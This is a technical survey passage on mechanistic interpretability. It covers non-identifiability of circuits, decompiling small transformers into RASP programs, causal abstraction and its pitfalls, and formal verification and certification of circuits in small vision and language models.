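More data may not fix an unstable search, because several circuits may pass a test equally well even with unlimited data. This problem is known as non-identifiability. The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to list every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then tested every subgraph on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

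Next they looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as true, and AND if the cut-off is 0.7. Both readings fit the activations, and later neurons may be consistent with either. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

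The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each placement by replacing an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then checking that both gave the same output. Across the two algorithms, 159 placements passed perfectly, not counting any covered by a more inclusive placement.

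Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers for up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

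These counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree, since adding one harmless connection to a perfect circuit counts as a new circuit. Still, the team considers most of the explanations in the XOR example incompatible, and choosing the simplest left more than one. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

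In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two published studies that gave apparently valid but contradictory explanations of how the same model performs an algorithmic task. They propose judging such explanations partly by how well they predict observations that researchers didn't have when they developed the explanations.

### When is it harmless to have several circuits?

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view in their work on XOR and draw a comparison to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different entities but predict the same results. If two circuits predict the same output for every prompt and every intervention that matters to the user, it makes no practical difference which one the user chooses.

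The faithfulness score can't establish this, because it tests only one intervention, patching everything outside the circuit. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right name, a circuit with only one of them scores 100%. That circuit implies that the model will fail without the head, but the model still gets the name right using the other. The circuit is enough to explain how the model can produce the name, but someone who wants to stop the model from producing it needs to know about both heads.

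A circuit also has to be faithful on the prompts where people will use it as an explanation. Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one subject-verb prompt and patched it on another to try to make plural verbs more likely, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

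## Can a circuit be written as a program or another formal specification?

A circuit identifies the parts of a model that matter on certain prompts but not the rule those parts follow, so it gives little information about the model's behaviour on other prompts. For some small transformers trained on a single task, researchers have extracted the rule as a short program. For language models, they have obtained only more limited results, such as an algorithm with one intermediate variable or a few neurons that force a particular output.

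### A programming language for transformers

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a dialect in which attention works through a softmax, as in a real model. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token and the position number at each place in the text. There are four operations:

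- `select` compares two variables and gives each pair of positions a score, like the QK part of an attention head.
- `aggregate` turns the scores into attention weights and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, like an MLP.
- `project` converts a variable into logits.

The team extracted the following program from a two-layer transformer that copies lists without repeated items. This version simplifies the notation and leaves out the special cases for the start and end of the copy.

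```
a1 = aggregate(select(key=pos, query=pos, "key = query - 1"), token)
a2 = aggregate(select(key=a1, query=token, "key = query"), token)
logits = project(a2)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and after a separator the model has already written 14 and 23. The first line stores the preceding token at every position:

| `token` | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
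| `a1` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current token is 23. The second line finds the position where `a1` is 23 and retrieves the token there, which is 6. The third line makes 6 the next output. This is the induction mechanism that copied "Sally" after "Aunt", written so that it applies to every list the model can process. An ordinary circuit search would produce a graph with an edge from each position where the matching token might be, and that graph would apply only to lists of one length.

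### From weights to a program

RASP is also the language of the programs that Tracr compiles into transformers, including Tan and colleagues' test models. Recovering a program from a trained transformer's weights is harder, because the transformer may not implement any short program.

Huang and colleagues begin with an exact translation of the model into a program, in which every route by which information can reach a layer has its own variable. In the first layer, for example, an attention score is the sum of four terms, because the query and the key can each depend on the token or on the position. Each term becomes a `select` line with a matrix calculated from the weights. The translation is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace each normalisation step. The number of lines grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer model with four heads needs 56 lines, and a four-layer model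 with four heads needs 16,201,616.

The next step is to search for a small part of the program that still reproduces the model's behaviour. Trainable gates select which lines to keep, with one penalty for changing the model's output and another for keeping lines. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the search first removes whole connections between heads and MLPs, then splits what remains into separate variables. It also replaces the remaining matrices with simple named operations, such as "same token" or "one position earlier", wherever this hardly changes the predictions. The two models above were trained to find the most frequent token in a string, and their programs reduce to the same three lines, which average the tokens and output the one with the largest share.

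The team counts a decompilation as successful if the program and the model agree on at least 90% of randomly drawn inputs. They agree on an input only if they make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. This test is demanding, but it covers only a sample of inputs and allows disagreement on up to one in ten of them.

### Which models can be decompiled?

The models in the study are small GPT-2-style transformers with at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 dimensions. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Researchers had previously conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task, so the team expected to decompile only models that generalise this way.

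The results largely agree with this. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, the team could decompile at least one model that generalised to longer inputs. On the other three (copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones), no model generalised and decompilation failed. The study also included 17 formal languages, or sets of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings made by repeating "10". Models generalised on 14 of these, but decompilation succeeded on only nine. It failed on the other five because no linear operation could replace the models' normalisation steps, so generalising to longer inputs doesn't guarantee that this method will find a program.

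The failures on models that don't generalise may occur because these models behave erratically on long inputs, in ways no short program could match. To test this, the team took six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs, and looked for programs that had to match them only up to length 50. This worked for three of the six. For the others, the match stayed close to zero, so restricting the input length doesn't always make a model easier to specify.

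For each of the eight tasks, the team also trained ten copies of one architecture from different random starting weights:

| Task | Copies that generalised | Copies decompiled | Distinct pruned graphs | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting between two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
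| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated item | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The link between generalising and decompiling is strong but not exact. On the interleaved task, the team decompiled two of the ten copies, although none of the ten generalised. The last two columns partly address the problem that many circuits can explain the same behaviour. For the most frequent token, seven different graphs gave a single program, because the program doesn't record which head or layer carries out a step. So some of the disagreement between circuits is about where a computation happens, not what it is. But for copying without repeated pairs, the programs differ too.

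Only part of an extracted program is readable code. Named operations replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. The rest are matrices or small neural networks that a person has to interpret. In the sorting program, for example, the first step mostly collects numbers slightly larger than the current one, and an MLP then picks the strongest candidate. The team inferred what the MLP does from its outputs on 12 sample inputs.

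Even so, a readable program can show why one model succeeds where another fails. One of the languages consists of correctly nested brackets, at most four deep. The extracted program averages the brackets over the text, as Gao and colleagues' list-closing circuit did, but it compares the result with the share of the start marker, which occurs exactly once. With $f$ for the share of each symbol so far, the model permits another opening bracket only if

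$$f_{\text{open}} - f_{\text{close}} < 4 f_{\text{start}}.$$

After the start marker and four opening brackets, the shares are 1/5 and 4/5. The two sides are equal, so a fifth bracket is not allowed. Both sides shrink in proportion as the text gets longer, which avoids the dilution that caused errors in Gao and colleagues' model on long lists.

Huang and colleagues did not try the method on large language models, and the current version handles only the type of position encoding used in GPT-2. They doubt that any simple program could describe a whole language model, because its training text is so varied. But they consider it plausible that short programs describe some parts of one, since language models contain induction heads.

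### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and test whether a network implements it. Causal abstraction gives a definition of "implements" for this purpose. A person maps each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network. The algorithm is then a valid description if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

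$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

$L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching intervention, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables.

Their example is an algorithm with four binary inputs. It sets $B_1$ to 1 if $x_1 = x_2$, sets $B_2$ to 1 if $x_3 = x_4$, and answers yes if $B_1 = B_2$. A network with the neurons

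$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), & h_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\\ h_3 &= \text{ReLU}(x_3-x_4), & h_4 &= \text{ReLU}(x_4-x_3) \end{aligned}$$

can do the same job. Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. Later layers compute

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|p-q| - 0.99\,(p+q)\big),$$

and $y = 0$ means yes. The pair $(h_1, h_2)$ stands for $B_1$, which is 1 when the two values are equal, and $(h_3, h_4)$ stands for $B_2$ in the same way.

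On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so the answer is no. If we replace $B_1$ with its value on a second input that starts with (1, 0), the algorithm has $B_1 = B_2 = 0$ and answers yes. The matching change in the network replaces $(h_1, h_2) = (0, 0)$ with $(1, 0)$. This makes $p = q = 1$, so $y = \text{ReLU}(-1.98) = 0$, which also means yes.

A wrong mapping fails this test. Suppose someone claims that $h_1$ alone stands for $B_1$. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0), the algorithm and the network both output no. If $B_1$ is replaced with its value from an input that starts with (1, 1), the algorithm's output changes to yes. But $h_1$ is 0 on both inputs, so replacing it leaves the network's output at no.

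A variable in an algorithm rarely corresponds to a few neurons in a language model. Distributed alignment search therefore learns an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The experimenter copies the values of those coordinates from one run to another, converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ and resumes the run. Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, and the score is the share of matches on test data. The map is usually a rotation, which fits the common assumption that models store concepts as directions.

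### When the mapping does the work

An invertible map can change which steps a system appears to take. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a system computes $B_1$ and the final answer directly from the inputs and has no variable for $B_2$. But $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $B_1$ and the answer agree, so a map can combine them into a coordinate for $B_2$. In the new coordinates, the system behaves like the original algorithm under every matching intervention.

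Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this can go. If the map may be any invertible function, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
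- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a layer's activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value any variable would have on that input. The third means that, after a swap, the map can set the activations to ones that produce the answer the algorithm would give. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn those activations into an output. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but note that the second and third can fail in some settings.

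Their experiments suggest that the last assumption is not always necessary. They tested an algorithm for predicting "Mary" after "John gave a drink to", using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names recur. With a neural network as the map, the score reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start.

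The most convincing reply is that such a map should also work on new data, as Sutter and colleagues say themselves. They describe the perfect match in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about mappings are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on unseen sentences, but scored low when the training and test sentences used different names. A test on new sentences is too weak if they contain the same names as the training sentences, because even a random network passed that test.

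Another reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the proof doesn't hold. Linear maps tracked the 410-million-parameter model's ability much more closely as it learned the task. But this restriction assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, and growing evidence suggests that models store some information in other ways. A low score may mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the map is too simple.

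Linear maps can also give false positives, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a thought experiment. It starts with a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural, then adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose this neuron has the value −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Suppose also that the model chooses "is" when the value along a separate direction in the same layer is negative, and "are" when it is positive. The value along that direction is −1 for both subjects.

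The map could instead use the diagonal between these two directions as a coordinate. The two subjects differ by 6 on the gender neuron. Copying the diagonal coordinate from the "woman" prompt to the "man" prompt adds half of that difference, 3, to the value along each direction. The value for number rises from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are". The intervention makes gender appear to determine the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

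The paper reports that distributed alignment search finds such features in trained language models, on agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The argument is less clear-cut there than in the thought experiment because it requires the two directions to operate independently in the model, which the paper acknowledges is hard to define. But the argument establishes that a high score under intervention is not enough to show that a model implements an algorithm. Someone who proposes a causal model should also check that the chosen coordinate affects the output during normal operation.

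### Axioms from program analysis

Another approach, proposed in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), is to set axioms that any valid interpretation must meet. The axioms are inspired by abstract interpretation, a method for analysing computer programs that replaces exact values with simpler descriptions to make the analysis feasible. For example, if a variable $x$ lies between 0 and 10, we can tell that $2x+1$ lies between 1 and 21 without trying each value. Similarly, the paper treats a mechanistic interpretation as a program that runs on features and approximates what the network does with its activations.

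The paper applies the axioms to two small transformers. The first does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and the paper uses an existing interpretation of it by Nanda and colleagues. The second was trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "A or not B" can all be true together. The paper develops a new interpretation of this model, using new variants of attention pattern analysis to interpret its first block.

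The paper's axioms give researchers a common standard for judging interpretations. In program analysis, a sound abstraction covers every value in the stated range, whereas the paper presents evidence that both interpretations satisfy the axioms but doesn't prove that they hold on every input.

### Neurons that are enough to force an output

A much simpler specification says that if certain neurons have certain activations, the model will produce a certain token. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, search for such rules in Gemma-2-2B. They edit a prompt by deleting or replacing words, hold the chosen neurons at fixed values and measure how often the output stays the same. A rule counts as sufficient if this happens at least 90% of the time. The search starts with the neurons that contribute most in attribution graphs, adds those that help and finally removes any that turn out to be unnecessary.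 (The nodes of such graphs are normally transcoder features, although the paper calls them neurons.)

When the model classified sentences as positive or negative, the rules preserved its output 92% of the time, using an average of only 1.5 neurons. Holding fixed the three neurons with the largest contributions in the attribution graph preserved the output 46% of the time. On a second dataset, where the model completed factual statements, the figures were 93% and 48%.

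These results show that the rules control the model well, but they are weaker evidence of how it normally reaches its answer. The algorithm multiplies the highest activation a neuron reached on any of the edited prompts by 6.5, so if that activation was 4, the rule holds the neuron at 26. None of those prompts would produce such a value without intervention, so the rule's condition is never true in an ordinary run on them. A neuron that strongly promotes a token can force the model to output it even if the neuron did not cause the original output.

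### Comparing models without stating the algorithm

Sometimes it would be enough to know that two models work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for this that doesn't require anyone to write down the algorithm. They create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. If a variant's activations are consistently more similar to those of its own original than to those of the other model, the two models probably use different algorithms. The resulting score, called congruity, is

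$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

where $s$ counts how often a variant was at least as close to its own original, over $n$ rounds with two comparisons each. If this happens every time, $s/n = 2$ and the score is 0. If it happens half the time, $s/n = 1$ and the score is 1.

The test was calibrated using six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two look for duplicates by counting. Each program was used to make 100 different transformers. Congruity was high between transformers with the same program, averaged 0.43 between those with different sorting programs, and was only 0.01 between those that sort and those that count.

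Average congruity on the name-prediction task was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. If the test is reliable, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8B. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. The test also depends on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so a poorly identified circuit could produce misleading variants.

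### What a model does and what it should do

A descriptive specification states what a network does, while a normative one states what it should do. A decompiled program is descriptive because researchers judge it by whether it matches the model, including the model's mistakes. The definition of sorting is normative because it stays the same however badly a model sorts.

Huang and colleagues have both a descriptive and a normative specification, because each of their tasks comes with a definition of the correct answer. The same is true of the 2-SAT and modular arithmetic models. In a compiled transformer, the program comes first and determines the weights, so it can serve as both. In causal abstraction, the algorithm's outputs usually define the correct answer, but its intermediate variables are guesses about how the network reaches its answer, and a network that used other variables would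 not be wrong. Sun and Toneva's test provides no normative specification, since two models can share an algorithm that gives wrong answers.

Only Yu and colleagues let the user specify what a language model should output. In their case study, the model must answer English prompts in Chinese. They look for neurons that enforce this requirement, and they report that fixing those neurons made the model meet it consistently. But another language model judges whether each output meets the requirement, so the specification is only as precise as that model's judgments. Most of what people want from a language model, such as truthful or harmless answers, has no definition as clear as the one for sorting.

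Even when both kinds of specification exist and agree, the model may still break the rule. The bracket program permits an opening bracket only at depths below four, a closing bracket only when one is open, and the end of the string only when everything is closed. These conditions are correct for strings of any length, which would be easy to prove. But the model the program came from handled only 98.3% of strings between 101 and 150 tokens correctly, so the proof would not hold for the model.

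## Can a machine check that a circuit meets its specification?

To prove something about a model or a circuit itself, a verifier has to calculate with the actual weights. It receives a network $f$, a condition $\psi_{\text{in}}$ on the input and a condition $\psi_{\text{out}}$ that describes forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that

$$\text{no } x \text{ satisfies both } \psi_{\text{in}}(x) \text{ and } \psi_{\text{out}}(f(x)).$$

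For the quotation task, $\psi_{\text{in}}$ would describe the permitted strings, and the forbidden outputs would be any that give the matching quotation mark too low a probability.

For a ReLU network, a verifier can in principle settle such questions exactly. Each neuron is either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, so the verifier can check one pattern at a time. But 50 neurons that could go either way allow up to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, patterns, so verifiers often calculate bounds on the possible outputs. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, they prove the claim. If they don't, the check may be inconclusive, because the bounds can be much wider than the true range. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes $a = x$, $b = x$ and then $a - b$. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks the ranges of $a$ and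 $b$ separately can show only that it lies between −1 and 1.

### Circuits that match a network in a whole region

Hadad and colleagues ask whether a circuit's outputs stay close to the full network's on every input in small regions around given images. Verifiers normally examine one network, so the team combines the two. They copy the circuit, fix everything outside it at constant values, and connect the copy to the same input as the full network. The result is one larger network with two sets of outputs. If the verifier proves that the two sets never differ by more than the tolerance $\delta$ in these regions, the circuit is input-robust.

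This still leaves the choice of constant values, on which sampled faithfulness scores depend heavily. A patching-robust circuit has to work with a whole range of values:

$$\forall \alpha \in H:\quad \lVert f_C(x_j \mid \alpha) - f_G(x_j) \rVert \le \delta.$$

Here $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit, and $H$ is the set of all activations the network can produce outside the circuit on inputs from a region $Z$. To check this, the team runs the full network on an input $z$ from $Z$ and the circuit on a fixed image $x_j$, and copies the activations outside the circuit from the first run into the second. The verifier checks every $z$ in $Z$ at once, but only for a finite list of images $x_j$.

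For the experiments, the team ran the same search twice, removing one part of the network at a time. One version kept a removal if the circuit still matched the network on sampled inputs. The other kept it only if the verifier α,β-CROWN proved the match for the whole region. The team made 100 circuits for each dataset, with these results for input robustness:

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size, sampled / certified | Time, sampled / certified |
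|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 filters | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 neurons | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 filters | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 filters | 0.01 s / 180 s |

The search guarantees that the certified circuits are robust, but most of the sampled circuits are not, even though they are only slightly smaller. The results for patching are similar. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the circuits found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with averages were robust to the full range of patches. On MNIST, the figures were 58.0% and 55.7%, and the certified circuits were also the smallest, with 17 neurons on average.

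These are all vision networks. Producing a certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes for input robustness and 90 minutes for patching robustness. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

### When is a circuit as small as possible?

A circuit that consists of the whole network would pass any of these checks, so a useful claim also has to limit its size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, using a toy network that combines six parts by XOR:

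| Part | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ | $v_4$ | $v_5$ | $v_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | 0 |

Equal values cancel, so the network returns $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it also returns $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one part whose removal breaks it. The pair $v_1, v_6$ qualifies because it needs $v_1$, although $v_6$ is useless.
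- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single part breaks it. This is true of $v_1, v_2, v_3$, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful.
- A subset-minimal circuit stays broken however many parts are removed. The pair $v_2, v_4$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and neither part does so alone.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest parts of any faithful circuit in the network. Here it is $v_1$ alone.

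On this network, a search that removes one part at a time stops at five parts, when one would be enough. It can remove $v_6$, but removing any other part after that makes the circuit unfaithful. The search stops early because adding a part to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as happens when $v_2$ is added to $v_1$.

If adding parts to a faithful circuit never made it unfaithful, a single pass of the search would always give a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness has this property, called monotonicity, under three conditions. The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust, the region for patches must include the region for inputs, and any mixture of activations from two inputs must be something the network can produce on a single input. The third condition is demanding, since even two neurons whose values always match violate it, because a mixture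 could give them different values.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. Suppose a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains part A and at least one of parts B and C. Leaving out A makes any circuit unfaithful, and so does leaving out both B and C, so {A} and {B, C} are blocking sets. A faithful circuit must include a member of each, so it needs at least two parts. The team's algorithm looks for blocking sets of up to three parts and calculates the smallest selection that includes a member of each. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search had already found a circuit of this size.

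### Checking a quotation circuit against a program

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, compares circuits in language models with a short program that gives the right answer. For quotation marks, the program returns the kind of mark that opened the string. The full specification has four parts:

- **Equivalence:** on every input in the domain, the circuit and the program choose the same token from a few candidates.
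- **Invariance:** inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the content of the string, lead to the same choice.
- **Edge necessity:** for each edge in the circuit, there is at least one input on which removing it changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if each coordinate of the final residual vector changes by up to $\epsilon$.

The restriction to a few candidates weakens the claim. A circuit could rank an ordinary word above both quotation marks and still pass.

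Robustness has a simple exact test if the model doesn't normalise the final residual vector. Let $m$ be the chosen mark's lead over the other mark in logits, and let $u$ and $u'$ be the two marks' unembedding vectors. The choice is safe exactly when

$$m > \epsilon\, \lVert u - u' \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. If the lead is 0.03 and $u - u'$ is (0.5, −1, 0.5), the sum is 2 and the choice is safe for any $\epsilon$ below 0.015. These changes come after the circuit has finished its work, so the test does not show how the circuit responds to a different prompt.

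Somani began with a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task. A three-edge quote circuit and a six-edge circuit for choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket both passed all four checks. Somani points out that with so few inputs, running the circuit on each one is enough to establish equivalence.

Verification was less reliable than this success suggests. After Somani retrained the same architecture, the verifier could not decide robustness for 64 of the 128 inputs on each task, although no violation turned up. The model's normalisation step was piecewise linear. The proof failed whenever a small change might cross from one piece to the next, but a version of the model without normalisation passed.

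### Why the GPT-2-sized circuit had to be built

Attention makes larger models much harder to verify, because multiplying queries by keys puts products of unknowns into the formulas. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with components that are easier to encode, then removed its normalisation, which raised its loss by only 0.0087. The attention products were still too difficult for the solver.

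Finding a circuit that was both small and exact was also difficult. One bracket circuit was correct on all 256 prompts used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A search on 512 prompts gave a circuit that failed on one of 256 new prompts. A third search, on 768 prompts, gave a circuit that was correct on all 512 new prompts, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The quote circuit from that search had 17 edges and failed on one prompt. Both tasks require the model to copy the type of an opening mark, so Somani attributes the difference to how this model spreads the two behaviours across its parts.

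Somani then replaced the query and key computation in two attention heads, selected for the quote task, with a fixed rule based on token identities and positions. Retraining the whole model restored the correct answers, but removing both rule-based heads afterwards did not change them, so the model was using another route. Most of this route had existed before the replacement, since removing the two heads from the original model still left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct.

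The final version therefore trained only the value and output matrices of the rule-based heads. Removing these heads also removes everything that training added, so the training could not create a new bypass, although the old one remains.

The verified circuit has three edges, which lead from the embeddings through the first MLP layer and one rule-based head to the output. It passed all four checks on the 1,280 prompts, and removing any edge gives the wrong mark on 640 of them. It is robust for every $\epsilon$ up to about 0.015. The whole check took 67 seconds and used exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. The altered model predicts ordinary text slightly worse, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 25.6 instead of 24.7.

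Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The proof covers the circuit in the altered model, and only on prompts that Somani also used to build the circuit. The proof does not show that the original attention heads followed the rule. The solver found a counterexample among very short artificial inputs that were not among those prompts.

Somani also tested programs proposed as explanations of two circuits from Gao and colleagues' work. He trained a small ReLU network as a surrogate for each circuit, then used a solver to compare the surrogate with the program. The quote program agreed with every example in the dataset, but the solver found an input on which it was wrong. After an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the circuit outputs a single quotation mark and the program outputs a double one. The bracket program matched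 its surrogate on every input in a bounded domain. This method leaves the original circuit unchanged, but its proofs apply to that circuit only where the surrogate matches it.

### What BlockCert certifies

In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) tries to limit how far surrogates can differ from a whole language model, one block (the attention and MLP of one layer) at a time. The surrogates are no simpler than the blocks they replace, because Andric copied each block's weights into a common format and ran them with a separate small program, without fitting or pruning anything. The remaining differences are numerical.

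Each surrogate comes with a certificate, a file that records the measured errors and digital fingerprints of the weights. Anyone can rerun the calculation and check the numbers. In the typical setting, a block counts as certified if its error is at most 0.01 for at least 94% of tokens and if tokens whose loss hardly changes account for at least 90% of the total loss. The main test for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, used ten prompts totalling 251 tokens. On these prompts, a model assembled entirely from surrogates had almost exactly the same perplexity as the original.

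BlockCert also includes a theorem about how errors in separate blocks add up. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has confirmed it. Let $F$ be the original sequence of $n$ blocks and $\hat F$ the sequence of surrogates. Then

$$\lVert \hat F(x) - F(x) \rVert \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} L_j.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest difference between block $i$ and its surrogate on the same input, and $L_j$ is the most by which block $j$ or its surrogate can multiply the distance between two inputs. Later blocks can amplify an error from an earlier one, so the theorem multiplies each error by the factors $L_j$ of all later blocks. With three blocks, each with an error of 0.01 and a factor of 2, the bound is 0.01 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.07.

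The theorem assumes that each $\varepsilon_i$ holds for every possible input, but Andric measured the errors on only a few prompts. Lean has checked that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, which nobody has proved for TinyLlama. For the measured prompts, the theorem is unnecessary because anyone can compare the final outputs directly.

The bound would be far too loose even with proven errors. For the five blocks that Andric examined, the upper limits on $L_j$ range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If the rest of TinyLlama's 22 blocks are similar, the theorem multiplies an error in the first block by more than $10^{100}$. In a separate experiment, Andric weakened the MLP in block 15, which caused a difference of 4.26 there and 42.23 after the last block, so the actual amplification over the remaining six blocks was only about tenfold.

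BlockCert can certify that particular weights gave particular results on particular prompts. This makes an experiment easier to check, but the certificate does not cover other prompts or explain what a block does.

### Claims about attention near one prompt

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse attention heads in ordinary pretrained models. They take one prompt and let every coordinate of every token's embedding change by up to $\epsilon$. They then try to prove that, under every such change, a head keeps attending most to the same position, gives a chosen group of positions at least a certain share of its attention, or keeps the spread of its attention within certain limits.

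Their method reduces the problem with separate ranges by writing the changed embeddings in terms of shared variables. In the example with $a = x$ and $b = x$, $a - b$ then becomes $x - x$, which is 0. Attention scores become quadratic formulas, with an extra error term if the model normalises its inputs first. Suppose another position's score minus the top position's is $-1 + 0.4t + 0.3t^2$, with $t$ between −1 and 1. This can't exceed −1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3, so the other position never overtakes the top one.

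The method also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the method judged each weight separately, it would have to allow for other combinations, such as the first two both being 0.5.

The table shows how often the method certified that the top position stays the same. For comparison, the last column gives the share of these claims that survived a search for counterexamples:

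| Model | Layer | $\epsilon$ | Certified | Survived the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) | second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small (124 million) | first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small | second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small | third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

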